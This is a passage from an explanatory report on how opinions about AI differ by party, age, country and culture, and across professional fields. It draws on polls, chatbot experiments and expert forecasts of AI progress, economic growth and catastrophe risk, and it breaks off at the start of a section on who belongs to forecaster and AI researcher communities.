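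The party gap also varies from poll to poll. The gap on whether AI is moving too fast was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll, but only 9 in YouGov's May poll and 5 in another that YouGov (2026) ran a few weeks later. In March, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology will end the human race.

Party differences can explain only a little of the age gap in the Annenberg data. Young adults lean more Democratic than older ones, but even if Democrats' share were 20 points larger among the young than among the old, a 5-point difference between the parties would account for only 1 point of the 17-point age gap.

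People with a degree were more likely than others to be at least somewhat concerned about AI (86% against 77%) and more likely to be excited, but no more likely to be very concerned. Concern and excitement were also both higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Of these, 50% were very concerned and 44% were excited, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

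## How do beliefs about AI vary across countries and cultures?

Most detailed polls about AI cover only Americans, who are among the people most worried about AI anywhere. In 2025, about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Culture is one possible reason for such differences, but richer and poorer countries also differ in what they stand to gain from AI, and people in different countries may understand the same question differently. There is less evidence on beliefs about machine minds, mostly from fairly small comparisons of East Asian and Western participants.

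### The most and least worried countries

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians across countries of 34% more concerned, 42% equally both and 16% more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half of adults, followed by Australia, Brazil, Greece and Canada (The National, 2025). It was lowest in South Korea and India, followed by Israel, Nigeria, Turkey and Japan. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the two lowest figures as 16% and 19%.

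The gap in concern about AI between the United States and South Korea is about 34 points, more than twice the gender gap in Britain, where 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned. Women were more concerned than men in only some of the countries, but in most countries people aged 50 and over were more concerned than those aged 18 to 34. In Greece, 59% of the older group were more concerned, compared with 18% of the younger group. The US age gap was small by comparison, so American polls are a poor guide to how much age matters elsewhere.

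Several other surveys have asked different questions, some in more countries. Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026 (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), and Gallup also surveyed 37 (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). The polling company Ipsos covered 30 in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. The largest sample is in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG that surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

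| Survey | Countries | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | 25 | Concern or excitement, with a middle answer | Medians: 34% more concerned, 42% equally both, 16% more excited |
| Lippert | 37 | AI's effect on jobs | More people expect losses than gains |
| Diego-Rosell | 37 | Positive and negative feelings | More positive than negative in 34 countries |
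| Ipsos | 30 | Excitement and nervousness about AI products | On average, 52% excited and 53% nervous |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 | Trust in AI systems | Three in five in emerging economies, two in five in advanced ones |

Gallup's result, summarised in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), is compatible with Pew's, although it looks much more positive. The Ipsos averages for excitement and nervousness add up to more than 100%, so some people must have felt both, and they would probably have chosen Pew's middle answer. People can also feel positive about AI overall and still expect it to destroy jobs.

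Southeast Asia is the most optimistic region about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several large surveys. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This reflects beliefs about speed more than optimism, since a profound change can be bad. AI researchers, who are a very different group from the general public, also expect faster progress if they studied in Asia than if they studied elsewhere.

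In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third put AI's development among their top concerns for the next five years. That placed it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The poll questions did not mention extinction or loss of control, so the answers show little about how countries differ on extinction-level risk.

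### Income, growth and trust in government

People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs, according to Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that, in the 47-country study, 82% of people in emerging economies reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Half of people in emerging economies had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies. Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, thinks people in emerging economies trust AI more because it offers them relatively more and matters more to their countries' development.

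Income alone does not explain the 2025 Pew ranking of concern about AI very well. Five of the six most concerned countries were high-income, as an income explanation would predict, with Brazil the exception. But the six least concerned were evenly split between rich countries (South Korea, Israel and Japan) and poorer ones (India, Nigeria and Turkey). Income may explain why India is less worried than Italy, but not why South Korea is. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, but people there expect AI to change their lives about as much as people in its much poorer neighbours do.

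Expected economic growth may predict excitement about AI better than current income does. Ipsos found that this excitement seemed tied to people's economic outlook, so people in a rich country could still be hopeful. But people's economic outlook may already include hopes for AI, in which case the two measures partly capture the same opinion. A fairer test would use economists' growth forecasts, or growth in the years before ChatGPT.

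Within many countries, people who use AI more or know more about it tend to be more enthusiastic about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of those who were online less. It is less clear whether use explains differences between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found both more use and more trust in emerging economies, but either could cause the other. Young Americans use AI more than their elders but expect worse from it, so greater use doesn't always come with greater optimism.

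Trust in government is consistent with the Southeast Asian results. People there were the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI, and someone who expects the state to prevent abuses has less reason to worry. But distrust of government can also make AI look better. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. National averages can't separate these explanations, because there are only a few dozen countries to compare and they differ in income, growth, government and religion all at once. Surveys that recorded all of these traits for each person could at least test whether, for example, Indonesians who trust their government are more hopeful about AI.

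### Who has felt that an AI was conscious?

The widest survey of beliefs about machine minds is CIP's Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. In one round of 1,023 people, 36.3% said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

This is about twice the 17% of Americans who told the Sentience Institute in 2024 that sentient AI exists, but the questions are very different. CIP asked about a feeling people had had at some point, and combined two experiences in one question. Someone can feel that a chatbot understands their emotions without believing that it has any of its own. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, listed some of the reasons respondents gave, and two of them sound like descriptions of a useful tool. Forty-five people agreed with "The AI was able to give the feedback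 I expected", and 38 with "By selecting what tasks I need".

CIP also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. About 58% found spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity convincing, and 54% said the same of learning and adapting over time. Only 36.5% were convinced by statements of empathy. Agnew points out that current chatbots can already do most of these things to some degree. The share of people who see them as conscious could therefore grow even if people don't change what they count as evidence.

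Agnew reports that respondents in Arabic-speaking regions rejected AI consciousness outright, while those in Southern Europe were open to it. This difference may be real, but the regional samples must be small. If the 1,023 respondents were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 15. Even a region with 60 respondents would have a sampling error of about 12 percentage points in either direction.

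Agnew also found that answers varied more across cultures among people who had never felt that an AI was conscious (a divergence score of 0.327) than among people who had (0.239). Agnew suggests that scepticism may depend on religion or worldview, while the experience of AI consciousness is more universal. This inference is shaky because the question had only two possible answers. Each region's "yes" and "no" shares add up to 100%, so both must vary across regions by the same number of points, and the difference between the scores must have another explanation.

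CIP's respondents seem to be unusually heavy users of AI, although CIP describes its samples as globally representative. Two-thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least monthly, far more than the share of Americans in Pew's survey who had ever done so. The 36.3% figure therefore probably describes people around the world who already talk to chatbots.

### Chatbots as company in China, Japan and North America

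Experiments can compare cultures more carefully than polls, though they use smaller and less typical samples. In one study, 675 students at a Canadian university, some of East Asian and some of European descent, rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups preferred the friend to the chatbot, by 2.85 standard deviations among students of European descent and 1.60 among those of East Asian descent.

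The students then read a text exchange between a person and a partner. The researchers told everyone that the person had found the exchange emotionally rewarding, but told some that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was human. Both ethnic groups approved less when the partner was a chatbot, but the drop was larger among students of European descent (1.26 standard deviations) than among East Asian students (0.88). East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot's company a quarter of a standard deviation more than those born there. This is some evidence that the difference between the ethnic groups comes from upbringing rather than ancestry, although students born in and outside Canada may have differed in other ways.

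The second study covered 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States, who each answered in their own language. Americans expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot less than talking with a stranger. Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more, and approved of a person bonding with a chatbot about as much as with a human. Japanese participants expected a smaller difference in enjoyment between chatbot and human than Americans did, but disapproved of bonding with a chatbot about as much as Americans did. They also felt more unnerved than Americans by the conversation, whether the partner was a chatbot or a human. Given these differences between Chinese and Japanese participants, a general "East Asian" attitude to chatbots looks doubtful.

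People can enjoy a chatbot's company without believing it has a mind. Both the Chinese and the Japanese participants saw more human qualities in technology than the Americans did. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites an earlier comparison in which adults in China and India also scored higher than Americans on such measures. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, but no more competent. The evidence on Japan is again less clear, because a comparison of chatbot users in Japan and the United States found that the Americans seemed more likely to see the chatbots as humanlike.

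### Does a belief in spirits explain it?

The best-known explanation is religious. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, argue that Buddhism and Shinto kept an older belief that spirits animate nature, including nonliving things, while Western religion and philosophy came to treat humans as separate and higher. On this account, people raised among animist traditions can attribute a mind to a machine more easily than people raised in the Western tradition, who may see a clever machine as a rival for humanity's special place. More than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, and Yam and colleagues think the old ideas can shape attitudes even among people who no longer hold them.

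Yam and colleagues present this as a proposal and say most of its mechanisms are untested. Other work supports one half of it, that animists attribute more mind to machines. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, found this in a mixed sample from 27 countries. In the United States, people who believe that technology has spirit also tend to see more mind in AI.

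The other half, that East Asians are much more animist, has weaker support. In a second experiment with 313 people, Spatola and colleagues found that South Korean and Japanese participants were more animist than Germans and Americans, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If animism were linked to perceived mind as strongly as belief in technological spirits is among Americans (a correlation of 0.59), that gap would produce a difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations in perceived mind. The true gap in animism could be larger, because the participants came from Prolific, whose Japanese and Korean users may be more westernised than their compatriots.

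The chatbot studies support the same conclusion. The Canadian students of East Asian and European descent did not differ in animism, though their attitudes to chatbots did. In the second study, the Chinese and Japanese participants were more animist than the Americans, but animism was an unreliable predictor when the researchers tested which traits could statistically explain the difference in expected enjoyment. The tendency to see human qualities in technology explained part of the difference in every version of the analysis. That tendency may come from animism, but it could have other sources.

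Familiarity with machines is another possible explanation for differences between countries. Chinese participants reported more exposure to advanced technology than Americans, so exposure may explain part of their warmth towards chatbots. It doesn't explain the Japanese results, because Japanese and American participants reported about the same exposure. Yam and colleagues add that contact with robots can disappoint people.

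Two studies cited by Yam and colleagues give little support to the idea that popular stories make Japanese people fonder of robots than Westerners are. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a heroic android, and Doraemon, a robotic cat who lives with a family and helps its son, while the best-known Western robot may be the killer in *The Terminator*. In one study, Japanese participants had seen more of robots in the media than Europeans had, but had met fewer in person and were no fonder of them. In the other, both Japanese and American participants preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, the Americans only slightly more so.

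Confucian thought offers a third alternative. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, it treats a person as part of a network of relationships who becomes fully human by filling roles such as child or friend. People could then accept a robot because it fills a role well, whether or not they think it has feelings. If this is right, a liking for robots in East Asia is poor evidence that people there think robots have minds.

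None of these ideas explains much about worry over AI. Three of the six least concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey were Israel, Nigeria and Turkey, where most people belong to religions that set humans apart from the rest of creation. The religious account would predict more concern in those countries. It fits the rejection of AI consciousness in Arabic-speaking regions better, but it would also predict scepticism in Southern Europe, which has a long Catholic and Orthodox history.

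### Do the same answers mean the same thing?

Questions about consciousness are particularly hard to translate. The usual words for it in French, Spanish and Italian also mean moral conscience, so Spanish and English speakers may be answering different questions about a chatbot. This alone makes CIP's contrast between Southern Europe and Arabic-speaking regions uncertain.

Even an exactly translated question about robot minds may mean different things in different cultures. Spatola and colleagues showed participants a humanoid robot in everyday scenes and measured how far they explained its behaviour in mental terms and how close to human they placed it. Western animists mainly placed the robot closer to humans, while East Asian animists mainly explained its behaviour in mental terms. The researchers conclude that Westerners take "Does this robot have a mind?" to mean something like "How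 human is it?", while East Asians take it to mean "Can it think and have emotions?" Each group had only about 150 people, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, equal scores in Germany and Japan would not show that people there hold the same beliefs.

People in some countries also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, while people in others tend to agree with most statements. If two people both feel that a friend's company deserves 5 out of 5 and a chatbot's deserves 1, but one of them avoids the ends and answers 4 and 2, that person will seem to prefer the friend half as strongly. This could explain some of the narrower gap between friend and chatbot among East Asian participants. But avoiding the ends never reverses an order, so it can't explain why Chinese participants put the chatbot ahead of the stranger, and that preference is one of the sturdier findings.

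By the same reasoning, South Koreans do seem to be less worried about AI than Americans in Pew's survey. If South Koreans merely favoured the middle answer, fewer of them would be excited as well as fewer concerned. But even among those who had heard only a little about AI, 19% were more excited than concerned, above the 25-country median of 16% for all adults.

Sampling is the biggest problem for comparisons between rich and poor countries. Pew interviews people by telephone or face to face in most countries. Ipsos and the Melbourne team use online panels, which in poorer countries over-represent urban, more educated people, who also tend to worry less about AI. An online panel of only Greeks who are online almost constantly would have put concern in Greece at 20%, about the same as in India, when the figure for all Greeks was about half. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public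 attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly. Over a year later, only about half of US adults used chatbots, though the Melbourne question covered other kinds of AI too.

Online samples probably exaggerate how hopeful people in emerging economies are. Some of the gap between emerging and high-income countries would probably remain with better samples, since Pew used different methods and also found more pessimism about jobs in high-income countries. Pew's figures also need care, because in several countries people with less education were less likely to answer. A country can seem unworried partly because many of its people gave no opinion.

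The rate of careless or confused answers also differs between samples. In the second chatbot study, 10% of American, 29% of Japanese and 34% of Chinese participants failed a simple check on whether the text exchange had involved a chatbot or a human. The researchers excluded these participants, but the main differences between countries remained when everyone was included.

Experiments within each country avoid most of these difficulties because they compare people who share a language and similar habits with rating scales. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two such experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, who talked freely with a live chatbot that was made more humanlike for some of them than for others. In every country, people saw more human qualities in the more humanlike version.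 But a design that raised trust and engagement in one country could lower them in another. People across cultures thus seem to respond to human cues in a machine, but differ more in whether those cues make them trust it and engage with it.

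## Do different fields forecast different timelines and risks?

In the most detailed panel survey, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists expect AI to progress at much the same pace, while the public expects slower progress. The survey shows little sign that economists doubt AI will advance quickly or that AI company staff expect too much of it, though both groups have that reputation. Fields differ more over the effects capable AI would have on growth and jobs. The widest gap is between some AI specialists and professional-grade forecasters, over the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

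### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and chose members whom policymakers were likely to consult. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, describes them.

| Group | People | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
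| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy specialists | 119 | Many work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | High accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments |
| US public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier research |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. On most questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and saw a 75% chance the figure would be at least 9%. Panelists also explain their answers in writing, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

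The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population, but this can't correct for most of these people having already shown an interest in this kind of research. The average American may therefore be further from the experts than LEAP suggests. To check whether careless answers explain the gap, the institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

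### Small gaps between fields and a larger one with the public

The institute compared the answers of each pair of expert groups on every question with a clear "more progress" direction. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, which the institute regards as similar to the 20 or so expected by chance. The extra 12 could reflect a few real differences, but the comparisons overlap, so one group's unusual answers to a single question can produce up to three significant results.

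With about 70 people in a group, these tests reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more, so they would miss modest differences. Still, differences within fields are far larger than any between them. A quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of the sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be under 10%.

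LEAP's panel includes only 20 staff from the leading AI companies, too few to show much about a group that probably does differ from other experts. In Anthropic's own survey, its staff expected far more of AI than the US public did. The heads of the leading companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median panelist does. The finding that industry staff resemble other experts therefore applies to the wider industry, and may not apply to the few companies that build the strongest models.

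Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median public forecast was that driverless cars would provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert forecast was 20%. But the groups overlap a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This probably means that the expert expects faster progress in about 58% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

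The gap between the public and the experts has since grown. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists answer on a scale where 7 means a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing more than half of the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

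In the same wave, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median member of each group thought that 80% likely, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). On the same assumption, the median expert gave 2065 as the year by which AGI would be 75% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply that the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough figure because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

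On a narrower question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. The institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These dates may be too late, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all three groups had underestimated recent progress.

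### A question about other people's answers

One LEAP result needs more careful reading than the rest. The institute described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. No official statistic can settle which future occurred, so the institute can score the forecasts against the panel's own vote.

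The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a probability. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and also objected that the figure described only which of three futures would fit best, so "rapid progress" might be the best fit even if the world did not closely resemble it. Confusing a vote share with a probability was the more serious error, because a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

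Two panelists could both answer 23% and expect very different futures. One is sure that progress will be patchy and that 23 of every 100 panelists will call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. The first sees no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid, while the second sees a 23% chance. The average answer doesn't show how many panelists hold each view.

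One contributor to the white paper at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, as long as the paper made clear that they referred to the best-matching future. After more discussion on the forum, the institute changed the wording in the white paper and the launch post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will call the progress rapid. The correction removes a headline probability but affects the comparison between fields much less, because every group answered the same question.

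The AGI question avoids this particular problem because it asks for a probability, though still one about the panel's future opinion.

### Economists, AI specialists and forecasters on growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three similar futures but asked for the probability of each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, despite pay of $100 an hour. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and continent made little difference.

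In the slow future, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the average probability of each by 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

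The groups again nearly agree about pace. Here the public does not expect slower progress than the other two groups, and it considers the rapid-progress scenario slightly more likely than they do. This could be because people who are unsure tend to divide their probability evenly across the scenarios.

The groups disagree more about the consequences of AI progress. The next table shows their median forecasts for 2050, first for what they actually expect and then assuming rapid AI progress. For comparison, the economy now grows by about 2.4% a year, and about 62% of adults are in the labour force (working or looking for work).

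| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, expected | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, expected | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Adults in the labour force, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The gap between economists' and AI specialists' growth forecasts is large, since an economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% a year and in about 13 at 5.3%. AI specialists also expected 8% unemployment in 2050 if progress is rapid, while economists expected 6%. But fewer than 50 AI specialists answered each of these questions, and no group's median forecast came near the roughly 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed.

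### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

People who expect different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy. Cunningham (2025) argued that the disagreement was mainly about AI's capabilities. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts, shown here for growth in 2030.

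| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the pace of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about AI's economic effects rather than its pace. The contrast is even greater for labour force participation in 2050, at 39.7% for economic effects and 0.2% for the pace of AI.

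Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, but this explains little of their disagreement about growth. A quarter of them give rapid progress less than a 7% chance, and a quarter give it 20% or more. The median economist expects growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid and 2.5% overall, so raising the probability of rapid progress by 13 points adds only about 0.1 points to the growth forecast. Even when economists all assume moderate progress, their forecasts differ by more than that, with the middle half running from 2.2% to 3.0%. The pace of AI would matter far more to someone who thought rapid progress would bring growth of 20%. The result therefore applies to economists, and people who expect explosive growth could disagree with them about both pace and effects.

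The method also understates disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for respondents' overall expectations. An economist who thinks slow progress likely and one who thinks moderate progress likely will forecast different growth, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economic effects. Counting it as disagreement about pace would raise pace's share of the total from 2% to about 10%, by a rough estimate from the published quartiles. Respondents may also have pictured different machines when reading the same description, though judging by their written reasons, most who departed from it seem to have assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

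Anthropic's survey seemed to show the opposite, since its staff and the US public disagreed more about what AI will be able to do than about the consequences. The two findings are compatible because they compare different groups. Economists have more similar views of what AI can do than Anthropic's staff and the public do, so their remaining disagreements are mostly about economics.

### Catastrophe

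In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. Over four months they made forecasts, read each other's reasons and tried to persuade one another. At the end, the specialists still gave a much higher chance of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did.

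The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. This gap of about 170-fold exaggerates the difference between typical specialists and superforecasters, because the institute chose people for their opposing views.

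We can use newer LEAP answers to examine whether expectations about pace could explain such a gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a May and June wave that asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
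| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The pace of AI progress matters much more here than it does for growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall figure at 2% by 2050, between the two rows. But if two forecasters agreed with the median expert except that one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates for 2100 would differ only fivefold. Most of the 170-fold gap must therefore come from beliefs about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, or from different habits in handling small probabilities. The comparison is loose, since an existential catastrophe is not the same as the death of a tenth of humanity.

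Superforecasters are not more sceptical than experts about smaller disasters. In the same LEAP wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters may still be far more doubtful than AI specialists about extinction, because disasters of this size have many precedents in other industries and extinction has none. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, so its record does not show which group to believe.

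The public's low figure contrasts with its gloomier view of AI's overall effect on the country, perhaps because people expect less powerful AI but still dislike what it does to daily life. In the spring wave, 39% of the public thought AI would make people worse at difficult decisions, and two-thirds thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts were about as pessimistic about relationships (68%), but superforecasters were less so (51%).

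### The case against asking researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, criticize surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues for assuming that AI researchers have special knowledge of the future. They argue that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided the field is, and that the survey's questions left no room for other ideas of what the dangers are.

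Their own survey asked about concerns and responsibilities instead. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 replies. The 7.6% response rate they report corresponds to everyone who began the survey, and the 4% that AI Impacts quotes corresponds to the replies they analysed.

The researchers were far more hopeful about AI's benefits than the British public was in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, but the two groups chose the same three leading harms.

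| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could have no positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Most chosen harms | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same |
| Fourth harm | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

The researchers came from 92 countries and the public respondents from only one, though British researchers answered much like the other researchers. Both surveys also predate the latest models. Even so, the pattern resembles LEAP's, as the two groups differ widely on what AI can offer and less on its everyday harms. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* breaks the researchers' 87% into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw a balance.

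When researchers were asked to name the one thing that most worried them, only 3.4% gave an answer that O'Donovan and colleagues classed as existential risk. They take this as a sign that such risks get too much attention. But the category is narrow, and they counted related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The four categories add up to about 10%, close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the most common worry. The true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

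Researchers' worries varied somewhat with where they worked. Those in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) as concerns, and to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Worries varied more with beliefs about AGI. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 2% named hype and 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 10% and 1% of those who did not.

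The criticism of forecasts is fair where a survey publishes one median and little else. It applies much less to LEAP or to Karger and colleagues, who collected ranges and written reasons and found that uncertainty accounts for most of the variation in economists' forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the people closest to AI are the least certain about it, but their data only partly support this. When asked how companies should be allowed to use public text and images for training, 5% of researchers and 25% of the public answered "don't know".

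### Why fields agree on capability and differ on consequences

New AI models appear every few months with test results that economists can read as easily as computer scientists can, and forecasters who underestimate progress soon find out. There is no such record of the economic effects of machines that outperform people at most tasks, so each field reasons from the history it knows best.

Economists mostly see that history as one of delay. In their written reasons for Karger and colleagues, they pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars could hold growth back however good AI becomes. Some other researchers start from the possibility that AI will automate research itself, so that new ideas produce more capital and more capital produces new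 ideas. Growth could then speed up without historical precedent. Both groups can accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about growth.

Superforecasters may be cautious about predicting extinction for a similar reason. Most of them earned the title on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or years, where the past is usually a good guide. AI specialists are more likely to reason from how a system might escape control, so the lack of precedent reassures them less. This is plausible, but the published figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

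Karger and colleagues' survey form displayed past data prominently beside each question, and they acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. If so, every group's forecasts are probably too near the past trend, and the measured differences between groups may be too small.

The public and economists also differ in their values, and better forecasts would not remove that difference. In the same study, their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 differed by only about one percentage point. But 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, and 48% of the public supported a universal basic income, compared with 37% of economists. Both groups favoured retraining programmes for displaced workers, including 72% of economists.

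## Who belongs to the forecaster and AI researcher communities, and do opinions vary inside them?

Most of the people who produce the best-known AI forecasts are men, and many joined a forecasting or AI safety group because the subject already interested them. Opinions inside these communities vary widely. Among researchers who publish on AI, gender, employer and seniority explain little of that variation. The region where they took their first degree matters more, and so does how much they had thought about the dangers of advanced AI, though it is unclear whether that thinking caused their worry or resulted from it.

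### Who is in each community

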